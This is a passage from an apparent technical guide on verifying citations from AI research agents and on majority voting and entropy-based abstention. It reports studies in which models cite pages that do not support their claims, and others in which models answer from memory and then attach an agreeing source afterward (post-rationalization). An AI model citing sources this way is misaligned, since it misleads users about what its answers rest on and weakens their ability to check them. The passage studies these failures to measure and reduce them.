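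A stored copy solves the problem if a cited page has gone, but if the page never existed, the model has to fix or remove the citation. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked it. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that it had already flagged. A model may also replace a broken link with a working one to a page it has never read.

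The harness can avoid much of this by rejecting any citation to a document that is not in its log. Anthropic, which makes Claude, offers a citation feature that cannot point to documents or locations the user did not supply. Each citation includes the quoted text and its start and end positions. The feature guarantees only that the cited passage exists. In its instructions for extracting named fields from a document, Anthropic warns that a field may come back without any citation.

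### Sources that exist but do not support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran the first three checks on web research reports by 14 models. A program fetched each cited page, and a model judged whether the page was on the topic and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the topic. But the pages supported only 39% of GPT-5 Mini's claims, the lowest share among these models, and 77% of Claude Opus 4.5's, the highest. For the three open models, the pages supported between 24% and 51% of claims, and most of these models' attempts produced no valid cited report.

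This makes clicking on a few citations a weak check. Each link will probably open a page about the right library, which is reassuring but is little evidence that the page supports the claim.

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls two of the models could make before writing. The table gives the percentage of claims that the cited page supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
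|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Scores for links and topics stayed above 92% throughout, so the agents were still finding suitable pages. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models had too much material to keep track of. Another possible explanation is that agents with more material make more specific claims, which are harder to support.

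The paper does not report how many citations each percentage is based on. The percentages for two calls could come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 (11 of 14) and five for Claude (4 of 5), so these starting points may be unreliable. Without them, GPT-5.4 still falls from 46% to 17% and Claude from 74% to 58%.

All of these scores may be too low because the judge may have seen only part of some pages. For the topic check, Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, about two printed pages. They don't mention a cut for the support check, but if they made one, a claim from the middle of a long document would count as unsupported. The program that fetched pages for grading may also have received less text than the agent did, for example because of a paywall.

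The second is that a citation at the end of a passage applied to every uncited sentence before it. Suppose the flaw-checking agent writes: "The service runs version 2.4.1. It uses the library only in tests. Versions before 2.4.1 are vulnerable," with a citation to the notice at the end. The notice supports only the last sentence, presumably the only one the citation was meant for. But the judge compares all three sentences with the notice, so the agent scores one out of three. Agents that write longer passages between citations would lose more, which might explain part of the fall in scores with more tool calls. The judge also gave zero whenever it was uncertain.

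A reader who sees one citation after three sentences may well assume it covers all three. Other methods also find many failures, and *HalluHard*, by Fan and colleagues, found many even when the models could search.

### Finding the step where a citation went wrong

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher summarises pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. A claim can lose its citation or change its meaning at each handover. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) built a test to find where that happens and applied it to three leading open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

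The test takes one sentence an agent wrote and compares it only with the text the agent received. A model first extracts every passage in that text that supports the sentence. If the passages do not fully support it, the error is a hallucination. The test then discards passages that had no citation. If the remaining passages no longer support the sentence, the error is reliance on uncited input. If the sentence passes both checks but has no citation, the error is uncited output. If it has citations, the test keeps only the passages whose citations all appear on the sentence. If those passages are not enough to support it, the error is insufficient citations.

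For example, a researcher might note that a fix is in version 2.4.1, citing a notice, and that the service runs version 2.4.0, citing the list of installed versions. If the orchestrator then writes that the service lacks the fix and cites only the notice, the sentence is true but not fully supported, because the notice doesn't show which version the service runs.

Hirsch and colleagues sampled up to 200 sentences or snippets from each kind of agent while the systems answered 20 research questions. The table shows the percentage with an error.

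| Role | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copied snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planner | 22.0% | – | – |
| Reporter, who drafts chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The searchers' summaries probably differ so much because MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarise one document at a time, while AI-Q summarises everything a query returns. This fits the idea that models get worse at tracking which source contained what as the amount of material grows. The strength of the model matters too, since TrajectoryKit uses a small model throughout and its orchestrator got almost everything wrong.

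Hirsch and colleagues traced each faulty sentence in the final report back to its origin to find out which errors reach the reader. In AI-Q, 84.7% of these errors arose at the orchestrator, even though the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. The orchestrator accounted for 52.6% of the final errors in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit.

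These shares partly reflect the order of the search, which starts at the orchestrator and stops at the first error. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the search counts only the orchestrator's error. Fixing the orchestrator's citations would then expose some of the researcher's invented claims.

Hirsch and colleagues separately tested two fixes to AI-Q, using 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with snippets from the pages those notes cited. The other added a line telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information.

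| | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q unchanged | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| With snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| With the added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |

The quality of the reports hardly changed. Both repairs require few resources and are worth trying, but the evidence for them is not strong. The standard errors on the recall figures are between 3 and 4 points, so a gain of 5 points could be due to chance.

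The test also makes mistakes. It matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q. With so few sentences, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 86%. The people labelling the sentences agreed only moderately before a third person settled their disputes, so some of the mismatch comes from sentences that are hard to label. A builder can use the test to decide which agent to look at first, but a person should check before blaming an agent for a particular error.

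### Citations attached after the answer was written

A citation can pass the first three checks even if the agent never used the source. A model may generate from its training the claim that a flaw was fixed in version 2.4.1, then cite a retrieved passage that agrees. Researchers call this post-rationalization.

Some systems are designed to write the answer first and search for sources afterwards. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a program that decides whether people are eligible for something under a law. If the model doesn't cite a source for a rule, the program looks for source text similar in meaning to the rule. The link may be correct, but it does not show what the model relied on.

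Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the source both supports the claim and influenced what the model wrote. In 2024 they tested this on Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents. After the model answered a question from five passages, they copied a few words of its answer into a different passage and asked again. If the model then cited the altered passage for those words, they took this as a sign of post-rationalization.

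It did so in 57% of cases when the altered passage was one it had judged relevant but not cited, 55% when it had cited the passage for something else, and 12% when the passage was random. The 57% is a share of these altered cases. The paper reports it as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, but the result does not show that rate for the model's ordinary citations.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still there.

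They also added a control, which was to run the same test without the planted words. The effect of planting is then

P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | words not planted).

When words were planted in retrieved but uncited passages, the effect was 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three sets of questions that draw on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a fourth that draws on other web pages. The rate therefore depends on the material as well as the model.

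The control rate in this version of the test is always zero, because removing the planted words restores the original passages and the model repeats its original answer, which did not cite the passage for that claim. The drop from 57% must therefore come from something other than the control, such as the model or the scoring. Wallat and colleagues counted only cases in which the original words reappeared in the new answer, whereas Khan and Bhuyan counted all cases.

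The control matters for passages that the model had already cited for another claim. When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in such passages, the model cited them somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time. These rates were high because the researchers had chosen passages that the model already cited. Without the planted words, it cited them 100% of the time. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the claim in question, the effect was between 11% and 20%. Wallat and colleagues' 55% comes from the same kind of passage and has no such control, so it is hard to interpret.

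A model that cites the altered passage may just be following its instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage does contain words from the claim. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check by hand how often it applies. Their test shows convincingly that citations follow matching words, but it is weaker evidence that the answer came from memory.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether models answer from memory. They changed a number, usually a date, everywhere in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If a model still gave the old number, it had answered from memory instead of using the passages. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still had a citation.

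How often a model answers from memory instead of the passage depends on how believable the altered date is. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, a model with 7 billion parameters answered from memory 4.6% of the time, compared with 16.3% when they moved dates by more than a century. Ignoring an absurd date is not always a fault, but a better answer gives both the date in the passage and the date from memory, and flags that the source seems wrong. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, did this in about a quarter of cases.

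Abbas and colleagues also found that a standard program for checking whether a source supports an answer did no better than chance at identifying answers the model had given from memory. They argue that no such check can do this, because a model that answers from memory cites a source that agrees with its answer. This is true for ordinary documents but doesn't explain their result, because the altered passages in their experiment no longer contained the remembered date. A careful checker should have rejected those answers, but this program missed the contradiction. How often automatic checkers miss contradictions is a separate problem.

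None of the other signals tested was accurate enough to use. The best ones compared the model's confidence in the date with and without the passages. But this comparison mostly measures whether the model could answer without the passages, and models often take an answer from a passage even when they could. At best, fewer than half of the flagged answers had come from memory.

For the company, the support check matters more than the check on use. If the notice supports the verdict, it does so whether the agent read it before or after reaching the verdict. The check on use matters when the documents change, because an agent that relies on memory will keep giving the old answer with a new citation. The company can test for this by changing the version number in copies of some notices and running the agent again. If the verdict should change but does not, the agent is not using the notice.

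### Sources that are wrong

A claim can pass all four checks and still be false because the source is wrong. The documentation of prov, a software library for writing provenance records, says a record captures "someone's account of what happened, not an absolute truth". Provenance records still make errors easier to find.

Suppose the maintainers discover that version 2.4.1 is vulnerable after all and correct their notice. Every "not affected" verdict that relied on the old wording is wrong, even though the agent read and cited the notice correctly. With provenance records, the company can search for the old notice's fingerprint and redo only the verdicts that depended on it, instead of redoing all 1,000 or waiting for someone to spot the errors.

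## Sampling several answers and taking the most common one

A provenance record helps find mistakes only if someone reviews it. Self-consistency, which samples several answers from one model and takes the most common one, requires no reviewer or new documents.

### The procedure

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method in three steps:

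1. Ask the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and to finish in a fixed form such as "The answer is 25".
2. Send the same prompt several times, with the model choosing its words partly at random, so that each run can reason differently.
3. Extract the final answer from each run, ignore the reasoning, and return the answer that occurs most often.

In one of their examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. When Google's model PaLM-540B always chose the most likely next word, it subtracted 20 from 60, left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two randomly sampled runs both reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

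For the flaw-checking agent, one sample should be a whole run, from opening the notice to giving the verdict. Searching once and repeating only the final reasoning could save the company money, but then a missing document or a misread notice would affect every sample. The company should also hide earlier answers from each new run, because the agent might copy them. In a long task, a builder can also take a vote at each step instead of only at the end.

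The vote checks the verdict but not the reasons for it. One run may return "not affected" because the service never calls the vulnerable function, and another because it misread the version number, yet both count as votes for the same answer. The company has to take its paragraph of reasons from one of the winning runs, and that paragraph may be wrong. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the sampled runs correctly answered that Albany, Georgia, is not the most populous Albany in the United States, but their population figures were slightly off.

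### Temperature and number of samples

A setting called temperature controls how random the model's choices are. If the model gives a possible next word the probability p, a temperature of T changes it to p^(1/T) and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose two words have probabilities of 80% and 20%. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, while 0.5 changes them to 94% and 6%. Near zero, the model almost always picks the likelier word, so the runs are nearly identical and extra votes add little. At high temperatures, each run makes more mistakes.

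Between those extremes, the exact temperature seems to matter little. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 or 0.7 and found that other settings also worked. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) took the most common of eight answers to each of 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. This method solved 38 problems at a temperature of 0.5, 40 at 0.8, an average of 39.3 at 1.0, and 37 at 1.2. Repeated attempts at 1.0 ranged from 34 to 42, so the differences between temperatures could easily be due to chance.

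Wang and colleagues took 40 samples per question but suggested starting with 5 or 10, which gave most of the benefit. For a yes-or-no question, the number of samples should be odd. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, shows that four votes are exactly as accurate as three if a coin toss settles ties.

A program can stop sampling once no other answer can catch the leader. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) gives the example of a wrong answer with five votes and a right answer with one, when only three samples remain. If five runs vote on "affected" or "not affected", three matching verdicts decide the result. If the agent is right 80% of the time on every report, stopping there takes an average of 3.6 runs per report instead of five, without changing any majority verdict.

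Taking more samples can also make results worse if they share a fixed amount of time. In Nitarach's test, the smaller model gpt-oss-20b solved an average of 31 problems with eight attempts per problem, but only 26 with 32 attempts, because each attempt had less time to finish.

### Matching free-text answers

Counting votes is easy when the only answers are "affected" and "not affected". It is harder when the question is which release fixed the flaw, because the program has to count different wordings of the same answer together. Suppose three runs give the right answer as "2.4.1", "version 2.4.1" and "the March release", and two give the wrong answer, "2.5". A program that compares exact strings will return "2.5", because it has two votes and each of the other strings has one.

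Matching too loosely causes the opposite problem. If two runs return the right answer, "2.4.1", and three others return "2.5", "2.5.1" and "3.0", the right answer should win with two votes to one for each of the others. A program that groups the three wrong answers as "a later release" will give them three votes, and the right answer will lose. *From Discovery to Decision* proves that merging different wrong answers can lower the accuracy of a vote but can never raise it.

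Wang and colleagues wrote that their method applies only when the answer comes from a fixed set, though it could extend to open text if a program could tell whether two answers agree. A second model can make that judgement, but it will sometimes be wrong. Having the agent end each run with a short field, such as a verdict or version number, and taking the most common value is simpler.

### The original results

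The table shows the percentage of questions that four models answered correctly in Wang and colleagues' tests. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The single answer is the one a model gave when it always chose the most likely next word.

| Model | GSM8K, single answer | GSM8K, vote of 40 | StrategyQA, single answer | StrategyQA, vote of 40 |
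|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% | 53.3% | 54.9% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% | 73.4% | 79.8% |

The vote used 40 times as many runs as the single answer, so the two methods did not use equal compute. But the extra runs alone do not explain the gain. Wang and colleagues also gave LaMDA each GSM8K problem in 40 prompts, with the worked examples in different orders, and took the model's most likely answer to each prompt. A vote among those answers reached only 19.2% accuracy.

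Voting among just a few answers may improve accuracy only slightly, because a randomly sampled answer can be worse than the model's most likely one. On a set of algebra questions, UL2 got 23.6% right with its most likely answers and 19.7% with single sampled answers. Taking the most common of five sampled answers got 24.9% right.

These results are mainly of historical interest because the models were weak at mathematics by current standards and made many errors that voting could correct.

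### Why voting works

As the number of runs grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that a single run gives that answer. A large enough vote therefore returns the answer that a single run is most likely to give. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a short proof.

Voting can help even when most runs are wrong, as long as the right answer is more likely than any single wrong answer. Suppose an agent names the correct release 40% of the time and each of three wrong releases 20% of the time. A vote of five, with ties broken at random, returns the right release 51% of the time, and a larger vote does better. If the agent instead names the same wrong release the other 60% of the time, a vote of five is right only 32% of the time, and a larger vote does worse. A single run is right 40% of the time in both cases, so you can't tell from single-run accuracy alone whether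 voting will help.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound on how fast the vote settles. If there are m possible answers, and the most likely one leads the second most likely by a margin g, then a vote of N runs returns some other answer with a probability of at most

(m − 1) e^(−Ng²/2).

In the first case above, m is 4 and g is 0.2, so a vote over 300 runs fails to return the right release at most 0.7% of the time, and the true rate is lower. If the margin were half as large, the company would need four times as many runs for the same assurance.

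This argument also holds when the most likely answer is wrong, and the same formula then gives the speed at which the vote settles on that wrong answer. Bay and Yearick (2026) therefore point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that voting accuracy is capped at the share of questions for which the model's most likely answer is right. More samples make the right answer more likely to appear at least once, but the vote can't select it if a wrong answer appears more often. Bay and Yearick find that a vote usually settles within a few dozen samples.

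### Five votes on the 1,000 reports

The flaw-checking agent gets 800 of the 1,000 reports right, and the company wants to know what five runs per report would achieve. With two possible verdicts, the right one wins if at least three of the five runs give it. If each run is right with probability p, the chance of that is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If all reports are equally difficult, p is 0.8 for every report and the result is 94.2%. The number of wrong verdicts falls from 200 to 58.

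But reports are rarely equally difficult. Suppose the agent is right 92% of the time on 850 reports, but only 12% of the time on another 150, which trigger a misconception such as treating any project that contains the library as affected. A single run still gets 80% of the reports right, but voting now improves accuracy much less.

| | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, five votes | Wrong verdicts, one run | Wrong verdicts, five votes |
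|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 ordinary reports | 92% | 99.5% | 68 | 4 |
| 150 misleading reports | 12% | 1.4% | 132 | 148 |
| All 1,000 | 80% | 84.8% | 200 | 152 |

Voting removes nearly all the slips on the ordinary reports but adds 16 errors on the misleading ones, where an occasional correct run is now outvoted. Nine runs per report would bring accuracy to 85.0%, and more runs would leave it at about that level, because the most common answer would already be right on almost all of the 850 ordinary reports and wrong on almost all of the 150 misleading ones.

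A split like this is realistic. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-120B judge nine times whether work by coding agents met each item on a checklist. It was right more often than not on 80.2% of the items. On the other 19.8%, a single judgement was right 10.5% of the time and a vote of five 4.4% of the time. A vote of all nine was necessarily wrong on those items, because the researchers had sorted the items by whether most of the same nine judgements were right.

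### The effective number of votes

A standard formula from survey research shows how much repeated errors reduce the value of a vote. Let r be the correlation between two runs on the same report, with each run counted as right or wrong. If r is 0, the runs are independent, and if r is 1, they are always right or wrong together.

The formula comes from the variance of the share of runs that are right, which measures how much that share moves around by chance. For N independent runs with accuracy s, the variance is s(1 − s)/N. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (N − 1)r, because each run now tends to move with the N − 1 others. Dividing N by this factor gives the number of independent runs that would have the same variance:

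N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

Nitarach notes that eight votes with a correlation of 0.3 count as only 2.6 independent votes. As the number of votes grows, the equivalent number of independent votes approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so votes with a correlation of 0.3 can never count as more than about 3.3.

In the example with 150 misleading reports, r is 0.51, so five votes count as 1.6 independent votes. The correlation arises only because some reports are much harder than others, not because the runs influence one another. If the agent got a report wrong once, a second run on it will probably be wrong too.

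Bay and Yearick stress that the formula is exact for working out how precisely a set of runs measures a model's accuracy, but that it does not give the accuracy of the vote. In the example, five votes removed 48 of the 200 errors, even though the formula counts them as only 1.6 votes. A high r is a good reason to doubt that voting will help much, but it cannot predict the gain.

Liu describes a cheap way to measure r. The company takes a set of reports with known answers and runs the agent twice on each. In the example, both runs would be right on about 72% of the reports, exactly one would be right on 16%, and both would be wrong on 12%. The correlation is the share on which both are right, minus the square of the accuracy, divided by the accuracy times the error rate:

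(0.722 − 0.8²) / (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.51.

Liu also proves that when a single run is right more than half the time, three votes will always beat one if pairs of runs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong answers. Here 16% is less than twice 12%, so the company can't be sure that three votes would do better. Liu's formulas give a range of 78.3% to 86.3% for the accuracy of three votes. The true figure in this example is 84.1%, but the company could learn that only by running the agent more times on the reports with known answers. If it had only a few such reports, the two-run figures would also be uncertain.

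### Models that reason repeat more of their errors

Most current models can write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how this affects voting, using two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, that let the user switch reasoning on and off. Models that reason usually also differ from those that don't in training and size, but each of these models keeps the same weights, the numbers it learned in training, in both modes.

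Each model answered 1,171 questions from five tests eight times in each mode. Four comparison models brought the total to 74,944 samples, half of them from the on-and-off comparison. For each question, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random from the eight runs would match. The table shows the averages for the two models. The first three tests are mathematics with open answers, and the last two are multiple choice, with four options in GPQA-Diamond and ten in MMLU-Pro.

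| Chance that two wrong answers match | 8B, reasoning on | 8B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 51% | 38% | 49% | 30% |
| AIME | 26% | 14% | 19% | 10% |
| AMC | 25% | 22% | 59% | 16% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 77% | 65% | 74% | 61% |
| MMLU-Pro | 75% | 60% | 77% | 59% |

Wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. This could be because a model with reasoning on gets only the hardest questions wrong, and hard questions may lead to the same wrong answer repeatedly in either mode. To check this, Althoubi looked only at questions that a model had got wrong at least twice in both modes. Wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough questions. Most of the individual differences are based on few questions, and four of the ten in the table could be due to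 chance, so the evidence is that they all go in the same direction. The evidence is also limited to two models from the same family.

Reasoning can make voting work less well, but it also makes the model right more often, which leaves fewer questions for voting to get wrong. With reasoning on, the share of questions on which fewer than half of the runs were right fell from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, a vote of eight removed about 25% of a single run's errors, both for the four models with reasoning and for the four without. On the other tests taken together, it removed 16% with reasoning and 9% without.

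The raw gains on MATH-500 were 1.1 percentage points with reasoning and 3.5 without. Althoubi points out that they differ only because the models with reasoning had fewer errors to remove. Those models were already right about 96% of the time with a single run.

Reasoning may still make voting less useful on the questions that remain difficult. On questions where some runs were right but fewer than half, voting produced the right answer 9.8% of the time for models with reasoning and 14.4% for models without it. Too few questions met this condition for the difference to be reliable.

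### Hard questions

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how voting affects accuracy on individual questions. Two small models without built-in reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, each answered all 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond about 64 times. A vote over 64 answers was less likely to be right than a single run on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

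Overall accuracy nevertheless rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were rarer but larger than the losses. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and two others correctly 15% of the time, and for each of those two it gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. Voting raises accuracy on the first question to nearly 100% and lowers it on the other two to nearly zero. The average rises from 30% to about 33%, even though accuracy falls on two of the three questions.

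"Backfires" is therefore a little strong if the aim is to get as many answers right as possible, but it fits better if particular questions matter. Voting lowers accuracy on questions the model already tended to get wrong, and it discards the occasional correct run that might have led someone to look again. This is one reason to be careful about treating agreement between samples as a sign that an answer is right.

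Both models are small, and Llama's single-run accuracy is barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so a stronger model should have fewer such questions. In Althoubi's tests on the same 198 questions, Qwen3-8B was right in fewer than half of its runs on 47.0% of the questions with reasoning off and 33.9% with reasoning on. The company needs to know this proportion for its own reports, and can estimate it by running the agent several times on reports with known answers.

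### Weighting votes by confidence

Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to runs in which the model was more confident, and compared each with a plain vote, which counts all runs equally. The methods used measures such as the probability the model gave its answer, the length of its reasoning, and its own judgement of whether it was right. None of the 280 comparisons, across eight models and five tests, showed a significant improvement after Althoubi allowed for the number of comparisons.

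Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues also found little difference in 2022. PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K when its votes were weighted by length-adjusted probability, compared with 74.4% for a plain vote.

Zenn and Geiping (2026) offer a reason in *When are likely answers right?*. When they compared answers to different questions, the answers to which a model gave a high probability were more often right in most of their tests. But among several answers to the same question, which are all a vote can choose between, probability did not reliably separate right from wrong.

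Bahuguna found that a model's confidence can vary little between runs. When a run of Qwen2.5-7B disagreed with the most common answer to a question, the model still typically rated its own choice hundreds of millions of times more probable than the next option. Its reasoning had probably already determined the answer before it wrote the answer's letter. For the 8B model in Althoubi's study, higher probability at that point was associated with wrong answers when reasoning was on and with right answers when it was off.

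These results cover weighting only. A system that discards the least confident runs before voting might do better, and Althoubi did not test one.

### Varying the prompt or the model

If a model keeps making the same mistake with the same prompt, using different prompts might make its errors more varied. Nitarach tried this on the 50 mathematics problems with gpt-oss-120b. The usual prompt asked for step-by-step work. Three others told the model to start with small cases, to work backwards from the constraints, or to identify the type of problem first.

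| Prompts for the eight votes | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| All eight usual | 39.3 (average of 21 attempts) |
| Five usual, one of each other | 40 |
| Three usual, five others | 40 |
| Two of each | 38 |
| All eight "small cases" | 37 |
| All eight "work backwards" | 39 |
| All eight "identify the type" | 36 |

The table does not support Nitarach's conclusion that more varied prompts make results worse. Two of the three mixtures scored slightly above the average for the usual prompt, and all three fell within the range of that prompt's repeated attempts. Varied prompts brought no detectable benefit, but each mixture was tried only once, which is not enough to detect a small gain or loss. A single attempt can be misleading. With a fifth prompt, which told the model to write code first, the model solved 41 problems on the first attempt, then 38 and 34.

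Nitarach argues that varied prompts could not have helped because the errors of different runs were already uncorrelated. As evidence, the paper gives 19 estimates of the correlation, all negative. But it estimates both the accuracy and the correlation from the same few votes on a single problem, so its formula gives −1/(N − 1) for any set of N votes, which is −0.14 for eight votes. The estimates therefore can't show whether the errors were correlated.

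The model made a much larger difference than the prompt. With eight votes and the usual prompt, gpt-oss-20b solved about eight fewer problems than gpt-oss-120b.

Different models can also vote together, but several weak models may then outvote a strong one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested a vote of 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, with one equally weighted answer from each model. The vote scored 84.3%, while the models' individual scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. The paper attributes the vote's failure to match the best model to shared errors, but the weak models must have contributed too, since ten of the 15 scored below 80%.

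The paper also says that majority voting does not help, but that depends on what it is compared with. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above the models' average of 74.6%. A company that does not know which model is best for its task would do better with such a vote than with a model picked at random. A company that has tested the models on its own reports should start with the best model and add others only if the combination does better on those reports.

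## Using disagreement between samples to decide when to withhold an answer

A majority vote returns a verdict on every report, even when the runs split three to two. The company can also treat the split as a warning, delivering a verdict only if enough runs agree and otherwise abstaining or passing the report to a person. Researchers call this selective answering, and they call the share of cases answered its coverage.

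### Trading coverage for fewer errors

The table applies agreement thresholds to the two earlier examples of five runs on each of 1,000 reports. In one, all the reports are equally difficult, and in the other, 150 trigger a misconception. A single run is right 80% of the time in both. The table's percentages are shares of the delivered verdicts.

| Runs that must agree | Equally difficult reports: answered | Wrong | With 150 misleading reports: answered | Wrong |
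|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 1,000 | 58 (5.8%) | 1,000 | 152 (15.2%) |
| At least 4 of 5 | 744 | 7 (0.9%) | 937 | 133 (14.2%) |
| All 5 | 328 | fewer than 1 (0.1%) | 639 | 79 (12.4%) |

If all reports are equally difficult, a strict threshold removes almost every error but leaves two thirds of the reports unanswered. With the misleading reports, the same threshold withholds 361 verdicts, 288 of them right, and the error rate barely falls. If a person needs half an hour per report, as the annotators for *VEX-Bench* did, the company pays for about 180 hours of work to avoid 73 errors.

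### Semantic entropy

For free-text answers, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a measure of how widely the meanings of the answers vary. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A language model can judge this.
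3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of spread. If group j contains a share pⱼ of the answers, the entropy is −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ.

Suppose the company asks ten times which release fixed a flaw. Six answers name 2.4.1: three as "2.4.1", two as "version 2.4.1" and one as "the 2.4.1 release". Three answers say "2.5" and one says "3.0". The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is

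−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90.

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if all ten differed. A program that treated each wording as a separate answer would get 1.50 and make the model look less certain than it is. The full method weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. This version uses only counts, so it works with models whose providers do not reveal those probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

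When there are only two possible verdicts, entropy and agreement rank reports in the same order, so using entropy doesn't help the flaw-checking agent. Entropy can help with open questions, but grouping the answers can then introduce errors. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The program put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

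Farquhar and colleagues scored semantic entropy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70. The models dated from 2023, such as LLaMA 2, and answered without documents because they made too few mistakes when given documents.

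The method also extends to paragraphs, which matters for the flaw-checking agent because voting on its verdicts doesn't check the reasons behind them. In one test, a program took 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4 and turned each into questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the program measured how much those answers and the original claim varied. This measure detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

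### Errors that every sample repeats

Farquhar and colleagues targeted only arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and said their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how badly the method does on consistent errors. They called a model's most likely answer a self-consistent error if it was wrong and 15 random samples all had the same meaning as that answer.

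On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy detected errors that varied between samples with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC for self-consistent errors was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Across four models and two question sets, AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for varying errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones.

These wrong answers get low entropy scores almost by definition, because entropy is about as low as it can be when every sample agrees. Right answers sometimes vary a little between samples, so they can look less certain.

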